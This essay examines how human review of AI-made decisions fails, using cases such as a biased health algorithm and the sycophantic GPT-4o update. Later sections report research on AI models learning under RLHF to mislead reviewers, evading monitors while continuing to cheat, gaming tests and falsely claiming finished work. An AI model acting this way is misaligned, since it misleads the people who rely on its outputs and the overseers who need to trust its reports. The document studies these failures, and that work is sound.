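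This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for it, so other firms may have changed less. But AI developers report something similar about themselves. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. The figures show roughly how much work there is to approve, but not how carefully anyone checks it.

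### Reviewers who would pay for refusing

A reviewer may understand a flaw, have time to object, and approve the design anyway. Suppose that refusing does her harm c, through paperwork or a manager's displeasure, and that approving a flawed design does her harm d if the flaw is ever discovered. If she thinks the design has probability q of being flawed, and a flaw has probability p of being discovered, she gains by refusing only if q·p·d is greater than c.

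Suppose the reviewer loses c = 1 by refusing a design and d = 10 if a flaw she approved comes to light. If half of all flaws come to light, she will refuse any design she thinks is more than 20% likely to be flawed. If only one in twenty does, she will approve even a design she knows is flawed, because she expects to lose 0.5 from blame and 1 from refusing. A self-interested reviewer therefore gains less from stopping flaws that are better hidden.

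Organisations often make things harder only for people who refuse approval. Allegheny County, for example, has required staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Such rules may prevent careless overrides as well as useful ones, and Green wanted researchers to find out whether they improve decisions. At the software company, blocking a pull request meant working against a target that management had announced to everyone.

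The blame for a bad approval may also fall on the wrong person. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argued that human oversight often lets an agency blame someone other than the leaders who adopted the system. In the formula, shifting the blame raises d for an operator who can't redesign the system and lowers it for the people who could.

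An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that reviewers may fail to filter out a flaw even when they know about it (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on the applicants' performance.

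Gaudeul and colleagues gave some of the professionals no AI. Others had a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Even so, people followed the advice in 55% of cases with either AI.

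Equal approval rates for the two AIs are a sign of rubber-stamping, but the professionals did not defer to the AI. They agreed with it about as often as if they had tossed a coin between the two applicants, so they were close to ignoring it. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. The advice still affected their choices. People without AI favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

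Participants in this experiment faced no penalty for rejecting the AI's advice, but they had a financial reason to accept its bias. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately (about 92% against 85%), and participants earned money based on that performance. In interviews afterwards, a small group of volunteers said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI. Someone who approves an institution's procedures for a living is likely to feel a similar loyalty. There is much less evidence on outright punishment for refusing, which would be hard to study in a laboratory.

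### How the law tries to require real review

European lawmakers have tried for some years to rule out purely formal approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Of the 41 policies that Green collected, 20 took this approach. Its weakness is the word "solely", which seems to let an organisation escape the rule by having an employee click "approve".

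Regulators and judges have tried to close this gap. The British data protection authority says that a decision remains automated if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender had then refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It rejected a narrower reading, under which the agency had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. In effect, the judges considered who had real authority over the loan as well as who had formal authority.

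The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. As *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* points out, the overseers must also have the necessary competence, training and authority. An amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products such as machinery.

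The Act's requirements for competence and training address reviewers' lack of knowledge, and its requirement for authority addresses their fear of refusing. The Act is vaguer about time and sets no minimum for each decision. Neither law requires anyone to measure whether reviewers reject flawed decisions more often than sound ones. Guidance on the GDPR uses a cruder test, treating a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. A careful reviewer of a very good system might fail this test, even though someone who rejected half of all decisions at random would pass.

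These rules also apply mainly to decisions about particular people or to particular kinds of system. When the director of the tenants' office approves a new standard letter and a fourteen-day rule, she is not deciding anyone's case. Article 22 might cover a later decision to close a tenant's file, but it probably doesn't cover her approval of the letter and the rule.

### Why people can safely approve aircraft and medicines

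People often approve things they cannot evaluate. Passengers, airline directors and transport ministers accept aircraft whose turbine designs they cannot judge, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it stabilises mood. These approvals depend on tests, inspections and experience that do distinguish what works from what doesn't, so they are not rubber stamps. An approver who refuses whatever fails the tests can have a low ratio without understanding what she approves. The optimists are therefore right that people who cannot evaluate proposals may still filter out bad ones.

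People who cannot evaluate what they approve can rely on a test only if it measures what they want. Randomised trials have exposed harmful medicines whose chemistry looked promising, most reliably when researchers counted deaths or recoveries rather than a proxy for them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming that this would prevent sudden death. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but a large trial then found that patients on some of them died more often than patients on a placebo.

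Inspectors can save time by checking only a sample, but they still need to be able to recognise flaws. Suppose 10% of an institution's designs are flawed, and an auditor who spends a week on each design recognises 60% of the flaws. If she examines 20 designs at random, she has a 71% chance of finding at least one flaw. If she recognises only 5% of flaws, her chance is below 10%. Sampling therefore helps reviewers who lack time much more than those who lack knowledge. Even an auditor who recognises every flaw, and finds none in 30 randomly chosen designs, can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 10% of the designs are flawed.

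A good track record is useful only if the next case resembles the earlier ones. An airline may fly the same model of aircraft for decades, and every flight adds to the evidence about it. An institution that adopts new procedures every month, each from a newer AI system, has much less evidence about any one of them. Plane crashes are also hard to overlook, and investigators independent of the manufacturer examine them. Someone who suspects a fault in an office procedure may have no such clear evidence of failure and no independent investigator to turn to.

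The director could borrow these methods. She could send the new letter to half her tenants, chosen at random, and the old letter to the rest, without needing to understand why one worked better. But if she compared the two groups by counting closed cases, the confusing letter would appear to work better. To get a useful answer, she would have to send someone to check whether the boilers were working.

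## Flaws that show and flaws that the metrics miss

A flaw is metric-invisible if it changes none of the indicators an institution acts on in a way that would prompt someone to act. The same flaw can therefore be invisible in one set of indicators and obvious in another. To test for invisibility, one would compare each indicator with the value it would have had without the flaw. The confusing letter is invisible to an office that acts on closures, queue length and complaints, but becomes visible if the office starts counting working boilers. The letter does raise the closure rate, but the director investigates only when the rate falls. A flaw that improves the figures may be harder to remove than one that leaves them alone, because removing it will look like a mistake.

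A flaw that no metric shows may still be obvious to people. Every tenant with a cold flat knows that something is wrong, and a clerk who has to explain the letter over the telephone may know why. Their knowledge becomes an indicator only when the office routinely collects it and acts on it. A flaw can also show plainly in a column of a monthly report that nobody reads. An office can ask its tenants what they know and read its reports, but neither helps with a flaw that no metric shows and nobody has noticed.

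### Five ways for a flaw to escape

The simplest way is that nobody measures what the flaw damages, as when the office keeps no record of the temperature of the flats.

The harm may also come too late. A neglected leak can take years to rot a floor, and by then the office may have replaced the letter twice and lost the staff who approved it. Kusner and Loftus warned in a 2020 article that machine learning usually predicts a single short-term outcome, which can hide a decision's long-term consequences. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

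A harm that affects many people may still be too small to stand out anywhere. Suppose that 10% of a city's 50,000 tenants catch a chest infection in an ordinary year, and that the letter causes 50 more infections by delaying repairs. The expected total rises from 5,000 to 5,050. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 67, and a cold winter could move it much further, so the city's health statistics can't show the 50 extra infections.

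Sometimes a flaw distorts the measure that should reveal it. The confusing letter reduces complaints even as service gets worse, so counting them more carefully would not reveal the flaw.

Finally, the office may have nothing to compare its results with. If every tenant receives the same letter, and the neighbouring cities have bought the same system, a poor repair rate will look normal. The office could compare this year with the year before the redesign, but only if it kept the old figures and nothing else changed at the same time.

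### How optimisation drains what a proxy leaves out

One might hope that a quantity nobody measures will at least stay where it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, set out a model in which it does not. People in the model value L attributes of the world, and they give a machine a proxy that covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The main assumptions are these:

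- People prefer more of every attribute to less.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it can raise it no further.

If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so it would not have settled.

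Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system that optimizes revenue and engagement at the expense of its users' well-being, and their formulas also apply to the tenants' office. Suppose the city values speed, low spending, sound repairs and help for tenants who struggle with forms. Each gets a score of zero or more, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The total value is the sum of all four scores, but the office's proxy is the sum of only the scores for speed and low spending.

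| | Speed | Economy | Sound repairs | Help with forms | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the system shifts resources evenly, total value first rises from 18 to 20 and then falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so it gives no sign of when the office should have stopped. A director who judged the redesign in its early months would be right to think it was working.

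Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identified a general condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy must end badly, a mathematical property called compactness. Loosely, it holds if moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If it holds and some omitted attribute can fall low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push total value below any chosen level.

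In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because the damage depends on how low the floors are. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty both matter, but the proxy covers only happiness. If both start at 2, the machine ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so total value rises from 4 to about 4.25. The floor under beauty prevented a larger loss. Compactness is also too strong because it rules out any scale of value that limits how bad things can get, and proxies can fail on those scales too.

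Neth proposes two conditions instead. The machine will miss the best outcome if every best outcome includes more than the minimum of some omitted attribute. It will leave people worse off than when it started if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The tenants' office meets the second, stricter condition, because its total value began at 18 and could be at most 17.3 with no sound repairs. An official can apply this test without knowing about compactness. She has to judge whether the city now has something unmeasured that no gain in speed or economy could replace.

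These results describe where optimisation ends, not how soon it gets there. In a real office, building codes may keep the floor for repairs well above zero, and some plumbers will do good work that nobody counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that total value rises if the machine leaves the omitted attributes untouched. On some further assumptions, it also rises if people keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most, provided that the machine doesn't change the world too quickly between revisions. Neth objects that people who could measure what matters most would hardly have needed a proxy. A more modest remedy, in Neth's view, is to stop optimising when things get worse. But someone has to know that the optimisation is making things worse, which is hard when the effects come late or could have other causes.

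### A health algorithm that met its own target

American hospitals offer some patients extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and many use software to choose those patients. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year.

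The software predicted cost well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The software did not use race, and a given score meant roughly the same future spending for both groups. The Society of Actuaries judged ten leading tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, so even an outside evaluation used the flawed target as its standard. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise concludes that the model would have passed a conventional test of validity.

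Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had different data, which linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to diagnoses, blood tests and blood-pressure readings. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because poverty and distrust kept some Black patients from getting care. Scores that predicted cost accurately therefore understated Black patients' need for care.

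The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, but their evidence came largely from the hospital's own records. The flaw was missing only from the indicators that people were acting on. Unusually for outsiders, the researchers also knew what the software had learned to predict, so they could trace the gap in health to the choice of target. They could also compare Black and White patients, which would have revealed nothing if the software had underestimated everyone's needs equally.

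The doctors who reviewed the software's suggestions corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those in the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions of the software that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second version looked worse by the old standard, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending instead of 16.5%. A hospital that still judged its software by cost would have had a reason to reject the correction.

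The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing data, and the researchers still hoped to bring the improvement into a future version. The test shows that people could fix the flaw once they had found it, but not how many patients got better care.

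Finding such a flaw may not take much data once someone thinks of a second indicator. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that can identify the biased target from a sample of 1,024 patients. But the tool can only select from targets that people supply, so someone must already have suspected that cost was not the only option.

### An update that users liked

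OpenAI had less evidence to work with in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's written principles for its models explicitly discouraged this.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, and it had added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the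 new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test that tracked sycophancy. It released the update on the basis of the favourable figures, despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and received them. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

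No metric showed this flaw before the launch, but people had noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call". It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good. Blocking launches on those grounds will help only if testers feel uneasy about flawed updates more often than about sound ones.

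Users' ratings were a poor guide because flattery affects the person who gives the rating. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, which they made sycophantic for only some participants. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and felt more certain that they had been right. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. The ratings came only from the participants, not from the people they had quarrelled with, who might now never get an apology.

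The experiment measured what people said they would do after a single conversation. It compared a flattering chatbot with one the researchers had designed not to flatter, so it doesn't show what people would have done without any AI. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* with a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and again found that sycophancy made people less willing to make amends. Participants' ratings rose with the flattery, so a company that trains on such ratings or uses them to approve a model will tend to get more flattery.

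OpenAI's mistake came to light within days, but it was easy to spot. The change was sudden, so users could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier. It was also extreme enough to look ridiculous, and anyone could post an example. Milder flattery has none of these features. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Harm that builds up over months would also be harder to catch. In the statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

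### Does serious harm always show somewhere?

People did find both of these flaws, and it is hard to think of a serious harm that leaves no trace, since its victims complain, leave or fall ill. But the people in charge can correct the flaw only if those signs reach someone who can connect them to the objective, and each of them can get lost on the way.

Tenants who give up and move out leave a clear trace, but the office counts them as closed cases. A total can also hide illness. In the health study, Black patients generated more spending on emergency visits and dialysis than equally ill White patients, which might have alerted someone. But they also generated less spending on surgery and specialists, and the software predicted only total spending.

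More has to happen before complaints expose a flaw. The victims must first realise that they have been harmed, and a patient who never hears about a programme of extra nurses can't complain about being left out of it. Then enough complaints have to reach the same place. Suppose the letter harms 2,000 tenants a year, one in 20 complains, and the city has ten district offices. Each office receives fewer than one complaint a month. A helpful clerk explains the letter to each caller and reopens the file, which solves that caller's problem but leaves the letter in use. If somebody pooled all 100 complaints, the pattern would be hard to miss.

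Even then, the person who sees the pattern has to know that the system chose the letter because it closed files. Otherwise, they will probably ask for clearer wording and leave the target alone. OpenAI was unusually well placed because it received the complaints, had trained the model, and knew which reward signals it had just changed. In the health case, the patients, the doctors and the manufacturer each had part of the evidence, but nobody put it together until the researchers obtained the scores, the medical records and the target.

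The optimists' point is therefore strongest for harm that is sudden, obvious to its victims, and reported to the people who set the objective. It is weaker for slow or thinly spread harm, and institutions that repair only what people complain about may change which flaws remain. The director could improve her chances fairly easily by giving one employee access to all the complaints and to the settings of the case software, and making sure that this employee's bonus does not depend on closures.

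## Whether repair leaves only the flaws nobody sees

Pessimists often conflate two claims when they say that repair leaves behind flaws that don't show up in metrics. The weak claim is that if people remove the flaws they can see, most of the remaining flaws will be ones they can't see. This is close to arithmetic, and it can be true of an institution that is steadily improving. The strong claim is that a system that learns from people's approval will produce more of the flaws they miss. This claim needs evidence, and if it is true, reviewing an institution's designs can increase the number of hidden flaws in it.

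### What a review leaves behind

Suppose an institution has 1,000 flaws. Reviewers can easily see 900 of them, and each review catches 95% of the visible flaws that remain. The other 100 are hidden, and each review catches only 2% of them.

| | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Total | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| After one review | 45 | 98 | 143 | 69% |
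| After two reviews | 2 | 96 | 98 | 98% |

Nearly all the remaining flaws are hidden, but the reviews created no hidden flaws and removed four. The institution now has about a tenth as many flaws as before. The example assumes that people repair the flaws they find, but some institutions have left visible harms alone for years.

How much harm the reviews prevent depends on which flaws are most harmful. If all flaws are equally harmful, two reviews remove 90% of the harm. If a hidden flaw does ten times as much harm as a visible one, they remove about half, and if it does a hundred times as much, they remove only 12%.

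The reviewers may also become overconfident. The first review finds 857 flaws, the second 45 and a third would find four, so hardly any seem to be left. A more careful institution might borrow a method that ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch another batch. If most of the second batch are marked, the ecologists have probably caught most of the fish in the lake. Two reviewers could likewise examine the original 1,000 flaws separately and compare lists. Each would find about 857, with about 812 on both lists. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of 904 flaws. The two lists together contain 902, so the reviewers would conclude that they had missed two or three, but they would have missed 98. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find.

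Software testers have long known about this residue. In *Software Testing Techniques*, Beizer (1990) described a pesticide paradox, in which every method of finding or preventing bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't deal with. Beizer agreed that the software gets better, but he also worried that people use the improvement to build more complicated software, which raises the separate question of how fast new flaws arrive.

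The visibility of real flaws is a matter of degree. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, with rates of 29% for two-point errors, 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so their approval ratio was about 0.6, similar to that of Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better AI. The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They changed their own ratings almost as rarely when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

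If there were 100 errors of each size, and five experts checked them independently at these rates, about 18 two-point errors, seven three-point errors and two four-point errors would get past all five. Two-thirds of the missed errors would be two-point errors, compared with a third of all errors at the start. This is a good result, because the errors that were hardest to see were also the mildest. Repair leaves more dangerous flaws behind when a flaw can do great harm but looks minor, as the fourteen-day rule does.

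Training can filter errors in a similar way to review. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) describes a language model that learned to turn word problems into equations using feedback from a solver, a program that calculates the best solution to such equations. In 516 samples, mistakes in defining the variables, which directly affect the solver's result, fell from 6.59% to 0.78%. Mistakes in the objective and the constraints, which the solver exposes less reliably, fell by less. This fits the weak claim but not the strong one, since even the less exposed mistakes became somewhat rarer.

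### How selection for approval can add hidden flaws

Suppose 60% of an AI system's proposals are sound, 30% have a visible flaw and 10% have a hidden one. Reviewers approve 95% of the sound proposals and 5% of the visibly flawed ones. After each round, training makes the system produce each kind in proportion to the number that reviewers approved. The visibly flawed proposals soon disappear. If reviewers approve proposals with hidden flaws as often as sound ones, their share levels off at 14%, and only the weak claim is true.

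If they approve 98% of the proposals with hidden flaws, the hidden share reaches 19% after ten rounds, 44% after fifty and 79% after a hundred. A difference of three percentage points in approval rates, too small for anyone in the office to notice, eventually leaves most proposals with hidden flaws. The strong claim therefore depends on whether a hidden flaw can make a proposal more attractive than a sound one. The confusing letter is one such case.

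A system may also drift towards hidden flaws if looking right is easier than being right. As *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains, when a reviewer wrongly approves a failure, training reinforces whatever the system did to produce it. Wrongly rejecting a success mainly slows learning.

Something milder happens with human programmers. Beizer observed that test suites "wear out" because programmers who hear about their bugs change their habits to avoid repeating them. The better the feedback, the faster the tests stop finding bugs. The programmers' code does improve, and they are not trying to get bad code past the tests, but a clean test result gradually becomes less informative.

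In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge only a sample of an AI model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the main model to score well on this predicted approval, but the predictions can be poor. In tests of several superficial biases, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a reward model disagreed with the majority of people 39.4% of the time.

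A mistake that fools only the reward model is less worrying, because people can recognize the bad output and reject it. The strong claim requires a weakness that people share with the reward model, such as a liking for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that training can amplify this preference until the trained model agrees with false statements.

### An experiment on convincing wrong answers

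*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder for people to catch. It used two models, both small by today's standards. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students, who could run the code and write their own tests, had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Reviewers in both tasks earned more when they judged correctly.

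The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because in a pilot study people had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. With all three rewards, training made reviewers approve more outputs but hardly changed how many were correct.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
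|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Of every 100 wrong programs, reviewers accepted about 30 before training and 48 after it. The weak claim would not predict that more errors would get through, because it concerns only the share of errors that are hidden. In one of the reading experiments, reviewers ended up less accurate than chance.

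The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort does not explain why they were misled. The reading model had learned to invent convincing evidence and to keep a false argument consistent, while the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the tests people tend to write. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the effect.

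*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, argued that the experiment was flawed too. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems. A model that cannot work out the right answer can raise its score only by being persuasive.

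Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passages and having a newer language model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. Missing text is therefore unlikely to fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the tests with human reviewers, so their results weaken the evidence for the effect but do not show that it disappears.

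*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the same critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues defending the design. They said they had withheld the passages from the reward model for this task to imitate real reviewers, who do not have time to check every answer against a long document. They agreed that leading AI laboratories might be able to afford training on full texts, but thought that many other companies could not.

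Both sides may be right about different institutions. If a system can find the right answer and its judges can recognise it, learning to be right is a good way to win approval. But if neither has the necessary facts, the system can win approval only by persuasion. The tenants' office is in much the same position as the model with the shortened passages, because its software records closures but never the temperature of a flat. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training can reward a system for misleading people, and say that this has happened in commercial products that learned from their users' feedback. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users fits that description.

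### Using up a check

Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a monitor, a second system that penalised the model when it detected misbehaviour. The model learned to misbehave in ways that the monitor missed. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) likewise reports that a monitor's score can fall almost to zero while a model continues to cheat.

An office could make the same mistake with an audit. Suppose an auditor flags files that closed suspiciously fast, and the case software loses points for each one. The software might learn to arrange more repairs or to wait until the fifteenth day before closing a file, and either would reduce the number of flagged files.

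The director could keep one check out of the score, for instance by sending an inspector to a few flats and keeping the results from the software. This would give her an independent measure of how the office was doing. But she will want to act on the findings, and if she repeatedly rejects designs that do badly on inspection, she will be selecting designs for their inspection results herself. That is safe if the inspector measures whether boilers work, because a design that does well will be one that gets boilers working. If the inspector only asks tenants whether they are satisfied, the inspections will gradually become less useful.

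### When trial and error stops working

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that if people can see the problems with AI, they can probably fix them, and humanity probably survives. He concludes that the worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly those in which this process breaks down, and he wants researchers to concentrate on them. This is the weak claim applied to possible futures. Setting aside the futures in which people see the problems leaves disasters that mostly involve problems they don't see. The argument does not show how likely such disasters are.

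Wentworth lists several ways trial and error can fail. An AI system might become more capable so suddenly that people have no second chance, or it might behave well to deceive them. Rewarding good-looking results may also reward hiding problems, which is the strong claim. But even without an incentive to hide problems, people can fail if they are mistaken about what they want or measure something else, such as how persuaded they feel.

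*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* replies to the essay by imagining an AI system of roughly human ability that developers have trained to accept correction. Skilled and suspicious overseers can read its reasoning and limit what it does. The author put the chance of success at about 11%, but denied that anyone could know in advance that the attempt would fail. The reply compares the overseers to a teacher who rewards students for solving equations. A student who answers correctly may understand algebra or may be reading the answers from smart glasses. The teacher can watch for devices, set harder problems and leave the room, and each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding.

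Wentworth answered in the discussion of that reply that this rarely works in practice. He argued that people who replace something hard to observe with something easier to see usually misunderstand how the two are connected, so they may not know whether a good result should make them more or less confident. The tenants' office illustrates his concern, because silence from tenants improves all three of the director's measures (closures, queue and complaints). A new design that passed all three tests would therefore be little more reassuring than one that passed only one.

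Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have made the most detailed recent case for the strong claim. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. They assume that the systems are not deliberately sabotaging the work. Some of the research still has no clear standard of success, and people judge it badly in predictable ways. Human researchers make undetected errors too, but the paper gives five reasons why those of AI systems may be harder to spot:

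1. Training for human approval concentrates errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
2. AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. One might give a file a name that tells the system under test what the test is for, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
3. Systems that share training data and methods tend to share errors, so ten papers with the same false assumption can look like ten independent pieces of evidence.
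4. AI systems produce so much research that links between their errors are harder to find, and reviewers have to hurry.
5. Some of their arguments may be impossible for people to follow.

Of the five points, only the one about training for approval makes the strong claim that something selects for hidden errors. The other four describe effects that would make errors harder to catch even without such selection. In the example of 1,000 flaws, if these effects moved 300 from the visible group to the hidden one before any review began, two reviews would leave 386 flaws instead of 98. Pessimists therefore don't need the strong claim if enough errors in AI-made designs are unfamiliar, shared or too complicated to follow.

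Bowkis and colleagues give limited evidence from current systems. They cite two models from the first half of 2026. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Nobody could have done these tasks honestly, so the figures are most relevant to cases where a system cannot get the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but predict that they will become harder to catch in later systems.

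Bowkis and colleagues also accept that trial and error corrects undetected mistakes in most fields. For example, many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, but abandoned the idea after contrary experimental results and a better theory. Correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test conclusively. They think it works especially badly in AI safety, because a single overconfident judgement could lead someone to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

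A tenants' office can survive a bad letter and try another, so it does not face the same danger. But it will learn little from the next letter if it still counts only closed cases.

### Dantzig's diet

The American mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. It efficiently finds the best solution to a problem with many constraints, such as choosing foods that meet a set of dietary requirements. Dantzig decided to plan his own meals with it and told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the computer recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

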